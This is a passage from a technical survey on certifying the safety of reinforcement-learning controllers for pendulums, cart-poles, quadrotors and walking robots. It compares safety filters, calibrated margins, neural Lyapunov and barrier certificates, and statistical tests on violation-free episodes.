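The tests of the complete filter used a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone that had to climb from 0.5 m to 1 m without tilting more than 10°. The filter reduced constraint violations compared with an earlier neural network filter, which had no certainty condition, and the agents earned about as much reward as unfiltered ones. The improvement was larger for the cart-pole and the drone than for the pendulum.

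This version left out the feedback gain, the linearisation error and the margin on the certainty condition, and it softened the constraints. The paper acknowledges that these simplifications break the formal guarantee. For the drone, each ellipsoid covered only 40% of the outcomes the model predicted. When the filter found no plan, it followed its last valid one, and once that ran out, it applied the agent's action unchanged. The results therefore support the certainty condition as a practical measure, but they don't test the theorem. Solving the planning problem is also still too slow for real-time use.

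### Invariant sets estimated from data

If the noise has no useful bound, a designer can ask for a set that is invariant with high probability. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates such sets without a separate model of the dynamics. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

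They assume a linear MDP, in which the probability of reaching any set of next states is a weighted sum of known features φ(s, u). The weights are unknown, but the features are the same for every set. The expected value of any bounded function of the next state is then also linear in the features, so ordinary regression can estimate it. For a candidate set Ω, the method works backwards from the last step:

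p_N(s) = 1 for every state in Ω,
pⱼ(s) = maxᵤ [estimate of pⱼ₊₁ at the next state − βσ(s, u)].

The method limits each result to between 0 and 1, and sets it to zero outside Ω. The deduction βσ allows for estimation error, and σ is larger for states and actions unlike those in the data. The method then keeps the states with p₀ ≥ 1 − ε and repeats the calculation with this smaller set until the set no longer changes.

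The deduction makes the method demand a lot of data. Suppose that each feature stands for one state and one action, and that β = 1. After n visits, all of which led back into Ω, the one-step lower bound is

n/(n + 1) − 1/√(n + 1).

With 99 visits this is 0.89. It takes 439 visits to reach 0.95, although the system never left the set. Good features reduce the number of visits needed because a measurement at one state then also provides information about others.

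A set may look safe by chance in the data the algorithm used to pick it, so Hashimoto and colleagues test the final set on new data. If it passes, their theorem supports its safety at a chosen confidence level.

They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Without the set, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the limits throughout. When a filter allowed only actions certified by the set, all 30 did. This was true for both learning algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with a deep Q-network. It fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA, a simpler method, probably because the filter restricted the fast movements needed to climb the hill.

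These runs don't confirm the probabilistic guarantee. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the deduction by hand instead of taking it from the theorem. The car's motion was also deterministic, with infinitely many possible next states, which 108 features cannot represent exactly. Even if it held, a guarantee for single steps would be weak over a long run. With ε = 0.001 per step, it ensures only a 1.8% chance of completing each 4,000-step run. The method also needs an initial safe set, a finite list of actions and a grid over the states, so it suits only small systems.

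### Margins that fail after training

A simpler approach leaves the model as it is and adds a margin to the filter's condition. In the filter that Kushwaha and Biron studied, the barrier function h has to satisfy

predicted h at the next step ≥ (1 − η)·h + ρ,

where η sets the permitted decrease and the margin ρ should cover the prediction error. They set ρ so that it covered 95% of the errors on held-out data from the policy that had collected the training data. On new episodes of that policy, it covered 94% to 96%. On the policies that reinforcement learning produced, coverage fell as low as 3% on a quadrotor task.

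The data were the cause. The collecting policy added very little random variation to its actions, so only about 3% of the variation in the inputs was independent of the state. Suppose someone records the cart while it always follows the LQR feedback, u = −x − √3v. The true rule for its speed, with ten steps a second, is

v′ = v + 0.1u.

But the rule

v′ = −0.2x + 0.65v − 0.1u

gives the same predictions on these data, apart from rounding, although it has the wrong sign for the motor. As long as the cart follows the same feedback, the error is negligible and so is the calibrated margin. If a filter has to slow the cart, however, this model makes it push towards the wall.

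A similar error occurred in the study's model of the three-dimensional quadrotor. The modeled effects of the four motors on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so one effect had the wrong sign. Coverage was still close to 95% near the policy that collected the data.

Kushwaha and Biron then repeated the data collection with much stronger random variation, using a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.02 to 0.05. They also split the held-out data by episode and corrected for angles that jump from +180° to −180°. The table shows the median coverage across the trained policies for each task, with the lowest in brackets.

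| Task | Weak variation | Strong variation |
|---|---|---|
| Planar quadrotor, stabilising | 72% (3%) | 96% (18%) |
| Planar quadrotor, tracking | 54% (18%) | 88% (39%) |
| 3D quadrotor, stabilising | 80% (10%) | 96% (85%) |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 31% (15%) | 93% (78%) |
| Walker | 23% (7%) | 64% (29%) |
| Half-cheetah | 18% (0%) | 53% (2%) |

The quadrotor medians came close to the target, but some individual policies remained far below it, mainly those that pushed the motors to their limits. The walking and running robots improved less, which Kushwaha and Biron attribute to contacts with the ground that the model cannot represent.

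Recalibrating the margin without improving the model was not enough. It restored coverage on the planar and 3D quadrotors, but the margins became 5 to 13 times as large. In one case, the largest correction the motors could make in a step was 0.71 times the enlarged margin.

Low coverage does not always lead to a violation, because an error matters only when the filter has little margin. For the agents trained with soft actor-critic, the filter had little margin on at most 3% of steps in the quadrotor tasks, but on 69% for the walker and 99% for the half-cheetah.

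### Why the calibration does not transfer

The 95% figure comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. If 99 past errors and one new error are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new one has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This result doesn't depend on the model or the error distribution, which makes the method attractive for neural networks and other models that are hard to analyse.

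Exchangeability fails when the policy changes. The updated policy visits different states and takes different actions, so the model's errors come from a different distribution. Recalibrating on the new policy doesn't fix this if learning continues, because the new margin changes which actions the filter permits, which changes the policy and therefore the errors.

Even with a fixed policy, the bound covers only one prediction, and a flight of 250 steps with eight barrier conditions involves 2,000. If the individual risks are added up, keeping the total below 5% means that each prediction may fail with a probability of at most 1 in 40,000, and certifying that takes about 40,000 held-out errors. Kushwaha and Biron found that their datasets were too small for such a bound on all the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, so the margin would have had to be infinite. They propose testing complete episodes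 of the finished policy instead, which requires no accurate model.

### When the model stays poor

For the walker and the half-cheetah, better data did not produce an accurate model, so Kushwaha and Biron adjusted the margin during training:

- if the prediction error exceeds ρ, ρ increases by 0.95γ;
- otherwise, ρ decreases by 0.05γ.

Here γ is a small step size. The increases and decreases balance when the margin covers 95% of the errors. This coverage holds as a long-run average but does not bound the risk in any one episode. The margin strongly affects both safety and reward.

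| Robot and margin | Steps above the speed limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, fixed | 31.9% | 3,095 |
| Walker, adaptive | 2.4% | 2,540 |
| Half-cheetah, fixed | 72.3% | 3,219 |
| Half-cheetah, adaptive | 0.0% | 2,710 |

The adaptive margin reduced the return by 18% and 16%. Some of the lost return had come from breaking the speed limit, so a safe policy could not have earned all of it. With margins two to four times as large, only 0.1% of the walker's episodes contained a violation, but its return fell from 2,546 to 318 because it mostly moved slowly.

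A larger margin can also improve safety without lowering the average return. When Kushwaha and Biron made the simulated 3D quadrotor 5% heavier, it broke its altitude limit in every episode. Replacing the filter's learned model with the exact equations for the original weight made no difference. The drone's thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of its reserve. With margins mostly two to eight times as large, the heavier drone was unsafe in 0% to 16% of episodes, depending on the policy. Over a mixture of disturbances, the larger margins raised the average return from 184 to 188 because fewer flights failed.

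No margin helped in a task where a robot had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. The filter looked only one step ahead, so it intervened too late for the robot to turn. The robot was unsafe in 26% of episodes, and margins up to eight times as large only made the filter's condition more often impossible to meet. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that this task needs a filter that looks further ahead, which would have to handle errors that grow along the plan.

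## How can a finished policy be certified?

Once training stops, the policy is a fixed function π, and the system follows s′ = f(s, π(s)). A designer can try to prove that a set is forward-invariant under this policy, or run the policy many times and estimate how often it fails. A proof covers every state in the set but relies on a model. Testing on the real system needs no model, but it only bounds the average failure rate under the test conditions.

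### A proof for a network with two neurons

The cart's LQR feedback, u = −x − √3v, can ask for more than the motor's 1 m/s². If the controller clips each command to the motor's range, the policy becomes

u = −1 + ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(y − 1), with y = −x − √3v,

where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is a standard building block of neural networks. The LQR ellipsoid covers only states in which no clipping occurs. Half-strength braking gave a larger safe set, with the boundary x + v² = 1 for a cart moving right. The clipped policy may keep the cart in that set too.

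The quantity x + v² changes at the rate v(1 + 2u), so it cannot rise if the policy brakes with at least 0.5 m/s² everywhere on the boundary. The boundary contains infinitely many states, but a few boxes can cover it. For each box, a verifier combines the worst position with the worst speed and passes the resulting y through the network.

| Speeds in the box | Positions on the boundary | Highest possible input | Result |
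|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.41 m/s | −1 to 1 m | +1 | undecided, so split |
| 0 to 0.7 m/s | 0.51 to 1 m | −0.51 | enough braking |
| 0.7 to 1.41 m/s | −1 to 0.51 m | −0.21 | undecided, so split |
| 0.7 to 1.1 m/s | −0.21 to 0.51 m | −1 | enough braking |
| 1.1 to 1.41 m/s | −1 to −0.21 m | −0.90 | enough braking |

After two splits, three boxes cover the whole boundary. By symmetry, the same holds for a cart moving left, so the policy keeps the cart in a set that covers 71% of the maximal safe set. The policy actually brakes fully at every point of the boundary, but the bounds are looser because the verifier treats position and speed as independent and so includes combinations that don't lie on the boundary. Smaller boxes reduce this error.

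### The same check for larger networks

For a drone, nobody can write down such a boundary, so a second network learns a Lyapunov function V, and the candidate set is a level set V(s) < ρ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, require the following for every state s of the level set inside a box B:

V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s), and s′ is in B,

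where κ is a small positive number. The next state then lies in the same set with a lower V. By induction, the system never leaves the set, and it converges to the equilibrium. If B lies inside the constraint set, the system also never breaks a limit.

The verifier has four operations:

- **Bounding.** It replaces each nonlinear function with one straight line above it and one below. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. The verifier carries these lines through the policy, the dynamics and V to get a number that no violation in the box can exceed. If this number is zero or negative, the condition holds throughout the box.
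- **Searching.** In an undecided box, a gradient method looks for a state that breaks the condition. One such counterexample disproves the claim, but an unsuccessful search proves nothing.
- **Splitting.** If the search finds no counterexample, the verifier divides the box and bounds each part separately.
- **Shrinking.** If it finds a counterexample with V = 0.8 in the set V < 1, the verifier can lower ρ to 0.8. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, do this while the verifier is running. The boxes it has already proved remain valid, so it doesn't have to start again.

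A learned V is rarely exactly zero at the equilibrium, so small violations near that point are unavoidable. Li and colleagues therefore check only the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. If V falls throughout the band, and no trajectory can leave through the edge of the box, the system enters the inner set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. A very thin band is enough if the goal is only to prove that the inner set is forward-invariant.

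A candidate certificate can be checked regardless of how it was produced. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and an automated solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them. The paper's problems include quadrotor models for which earlier work had reported no formal proof of invariance.

### Proofs for quadrotors

Most formal results concern a planar quadrotor, which moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) also gave the first formal neural certificate for a version that senses its surroundings only through lidar. That version has eight variables, including the errors in its state estimate. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, worked with ten variables but proved a different property.

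| Source | State variables | Property | Volume of the region | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* | 6 | invariance and convergence | 3.29 | 1.1 hours |
| Shi and colleagues | 6 | invariance and convergence | 54.39 | 49 seconds |
| *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* | 8 | invariance and convergence | 0.0000000067 | 8.9 hours |
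| Shi and colleagues | 8 | invariance and convergence | 0.0000011 | 0.8 hours |
| Li and colleagues | 6, continuous time | invariance only | not given | 58 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | 10 | contraction | not given | under 10 minutes, with training |

The earlier methods trained on individual counterexamples, which removes violations but can leave the verifier's bounds loose. Shi and colleagues train on the bounds themselves. They divide the state space into boxes and keep splitting the difficult ones. For the six-variable quadrotor, this raised the number of boxes from 46,000 to 29 million, and by the end of training the bounds already proved the condition in 95.6% of them. The final verification starts from these boxes, so it takes only 49 seconds, but training takes another 1.5 hours.

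The verified region fills about 1% of the box that Shi and colleagues searched. In six dimensions, a smaller box with 1% of the volume is still 46% as wide in every direction, so the region is less restrictive than the percentage suggests. With eight variables, the share is only about 0.1%.

Contraction means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially while they and the shortest path between them remain in the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the region to be forward-invariant. A designer would still have to show that the drone stays inside.

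Another kind of proof covers a fixed number of steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, verify that every trajectory from a set of starting states reaches a goal region within those steps and avoids the failure set. They bound the network and the dynamics together and split whichever makes the bounds too loose. If the goal region is a terminal safe set whose controller then takes over, the proof also guarantees safety from then on.

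All these proofs are about equations. In a benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), even the quadrotor's equations are a neural network trained to approximate the real ones. A proof about this network guarantees nothing about a drone unless the approximation error is bounded. Some proofs allow for disturbances. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) finds a forward-invariant region for a planar quadrotor in wind, but only if the wind accelerates the drone by at most 0.003 m/s².

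### Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning

The controllers in the table learned together with their certificates. A policy from PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC) comes without one, and its designer may not want to retrain it. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, leave such a policy unchanged and build V from its value function plus a learned correction. V doesn't have to fall at every step, only on a weighted average over the next M steps:

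(σ₁V(s₁) + … + σ_M V(s_M))/M < V(s),

where the weights σᵢ average at least 1. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, V may rise from 1 to 1.5 if it then falls to 0.2, because the weighted average is 0.46. A pendulum that has to swing away from its target to gain momentum can meet this condition more easily than the usual one.

Long and colleagues tested the condition at 10,000 states for three pendulum policies and at a million states for two cart-pole policies. It held at every state tested, but this does not prove that it holds at the states in between. They obtained formal proofs only for controllers that they trained together with V, using fixed weights. For these controllers, raising M from 1 to 3 doubled the pendulum's certified region and enlarged the planar quadrotor's by 10%.

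With M above 1, the region is no longer forward-invariant, because the system may leave it for a few steps before returning. The formal check therefore also requires the system to stay within a larger box during those steps. For the certificate to establish safety, the whole box, not just the region, must lie inside the constraint set.

Li and colleagues' work on a full quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, shows the limits of sampling. They simulated more than a million trajectories from the learned set, and all of them converged to hover. However, a longer gradient search found states where V rises. These states don't necessarily lead to a crash, but they mean that this V can't be used to prove anything about the set.

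Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, also checked their certificate for a 12-variable quadrotor only at sampled states. They learned a barrier function for a single obstacle, in coordinates relative to the drone, and reused it for every obstacle on new maps. This works only if the coordinates contain everything that affects how they change. For example, a drone below an obstacle can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it, whereas one above can brake with thrust. The barrier function therefore needs the obstacle's direction as an input to distinguish these cases. Even a full proof of the barrier condition would show only that some admissible input keeps the drone safe, so the drone would still need the filter that selects this input.

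### A filter with a structure that can be checked

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, make verification easier by restricting the form of the network. A predictive safety filter for a linear system solves a quadratic programme whose constraints come from the model. Their filter solves one of the same form,

minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + Ws + b ≥ 0,

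and applies the first input in y. P is fixed, and q contains the proposed input. H, W and b, which would normally come from the model, are learned with PPO from rewards for safety and for small corrections. The network consists of a fixed number of solver iterations, typically ten.

The advantage of this form is that a few equations describe the solution exactly. Suppose a filter for the cart minimises ½(u − û)² subject to u ≤ ℓ(s), where û is the proposed input and ℓ is a learned limit. Its output u is then the only number that satisfies

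u − û + μ = 0, u ≤ ℓ(s), μ ≥ 0 and μ(ℓ(s) − u) = 0

for some μ. For û = 1 and ℓ = −0.5, the solution is u = −0.5 with μ = 1.5. For û = −0.8, it is u = −0.8 with μ = 0. A verifier can add these conditions to its own problem and treat û as unknown, so the result holds for any policy that proposes inputs to the filter.

The theorem applies to a linear system s′ = As + Bu and a polytope Gs ≤ c. It is based on the largest amount by which the next state could leave the polytope, over all states inside and all proposed inputs. If this amount is zero or less, the polytope is forward-invariant under the filter. The exact maximum is hard to find, so Yin and colleagues propose a relaxation that never underestimates it. If the relaxed maximum is positive, the test is inconclusive.

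The filter is model-free only in training, because the certificate needs A and B. The certificate also assumes that the learned programme has a solution and that the solver has converged to it, which ten iterations don't ensure. The theorem doesn't include the condition that the motor can supply the filter's input, so a designer would have to add it.

The paper reports violation rates for its experiments but no computed certificate. In the cart-pole task with the strongest disturbance of the control signal, the system broke the limits on 85% of steps without a filter and on 9.6% with an ordinary neural network as the filter. The learned quadratic programme had no violations in 100 episodes. The theorem would not have covered these simulations because their dynamics were nonlinear.

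### What violation-free episodes show

A clean record of this kind still limits the failure rate. If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the probability that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Episodes without a violation | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
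| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Each policy that chose among certified gains made 40 clean hover flights, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as one flight in 14. PS2-RL had 10,000 clean episodes per task, but they came from ten separately trained policies, so the 0.03% limit applies to the average of the ten. The limit for any one of them is 0.3%. Supporting the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure.

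Multiplying the probabilities requires independent trials. Running a deterministic policy 40 times from the same state in a deterministic simulator produces the same flight 40 times. The steps within a flight are not independent either, so 40 flights of 1,000 steps don't count as 40,000 trials.

The starting states in the test also have to match those in real use. Suppose that 300 test episodes have no failures, but 2% of real flights start in conditions that the test never included. All of those flights could fail, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 1%.

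Selecting a policy by its test result weakens the evidence too. If ten policies each fail in 7.2% of episodes, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them completes 40 episodes without a violation. A designer who picks that policy and reports its violation-free test would be misled about its safety.

### Testing margins in a fixed order

The same problem arises when a designer tries several settings of a safety filter and keeps one that passes. Kushwaha and Biron avoid it by fixing the order of the tests in advance. For each policy, they multiplied the filter's calibrated margin by 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, in that order, and ran 300 new episodes at each setting. A setting passed if at most eight episodes were unsafe. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the probability of passing is below 5%. The procedure stops at the first setting that fails and returns the last one that passed.

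The procedure can return a setting with a failure rate above 5% only if it passes the first such setting in the order. The probability of this is at most 5%, however many settings follow, because testing ends if that setting doesn't pass. The proof doesn't use the filter's model, so it holds even if the model is poor.

They applied this to 120 policies trained with SAC, with and without penalties or Lagrange multipliers. Without a filter, 78 passed a single test. With a filter added after training, 114 were certified. The number of certified policies rose most for plain SAC on the cart-pole and on the walking and running robots, from 0 to 20 out of 20. On the cart-pole and the quadrotors, the filter barely reduced reward. On the walking and running robots, it reduced the average return of plain SAC from 7,267 to 543.

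Certification on two navigation tasks depended on the filter. When a robot had to circle inside a square, all ten policies trained with the filter were certified without any margin. When the robot had to turn away from a wall, a task on which the one-step filter failed, three of the five PPO policies were certified but none of the five SAC policies were.

The test can also reject policies that are safe enough. A policy with a true failure rate of 3% passes one test of 300 episodes slightly less than half the time. On the cart-pole, the largest margin made the filter's conditions impossible to satisfy together, so the procedure stopped at the first setting. Kushwaha and Biron then tried a second order with smaller margins, and all the policies trained with the filter passed. Because they chose this order after seeing the first one fail, the probability of a wrong certificate is at most 10%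 instead of 5%.

A certificate also covers only the type of failure that the test counts. In this study, an episode counted as unsafe if it broke a limit that the filter protected. All five SAC policies trained with the filter for 3D quadrotor tracking were certified, yet they exceeded other limits, such as those on velocity and tilt, on 12.6% of steps. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for all the limits during training reduced this to 0.0%.

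### What each certificate can miss

| | Proof of forward invariance | Test on new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | every state in the set, for all time | the average over the tested starts, for one episode length |
| Can miss | anything the model leaves out, such as delays or a weak motor | rare failures, and conditions that seldom occur in the test |
| No longer applies if | the policy or the dynamics change, or the system leaves the set | the policy, the dynamics, the starting states or the task change |

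A failure that occurs in one flight out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 episodes. A proof would detect it if the model contains its cause. The average failure rate can also be low even when one condition is dangerous. Kushwaha and Biron certified 19 of 20 quadrotor policies under a random mixture of six conditions, one of which was the 5% heavier drone. The worst policy failed in 16% of the heavy flights. A policy that failed at that rate in heavy flights and never otherwise would have an overall failure rate of 2.7%, below the 5% limit, but an operator who always carried the extra weight would face the 16% rate.

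Both certificates apply only to the policy that was certified, so even a small update from further learning requires a new proof or a new set of episodes. A change in the drone can matter just as much. The SAC policies that failed in every episode with the heavier 3D quadrotor had all passed the test at the original weight. A proof for the original weight would not have applied to the heavier drone either.

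One operational advantage of a proof is that the onboard computer can evaluate V at every step and hand control to a backup policy as the state approaches the edge of the verified set. An estimated failure rate can't provide this warning because it doesn't distinguish safe states from dangerous ones.
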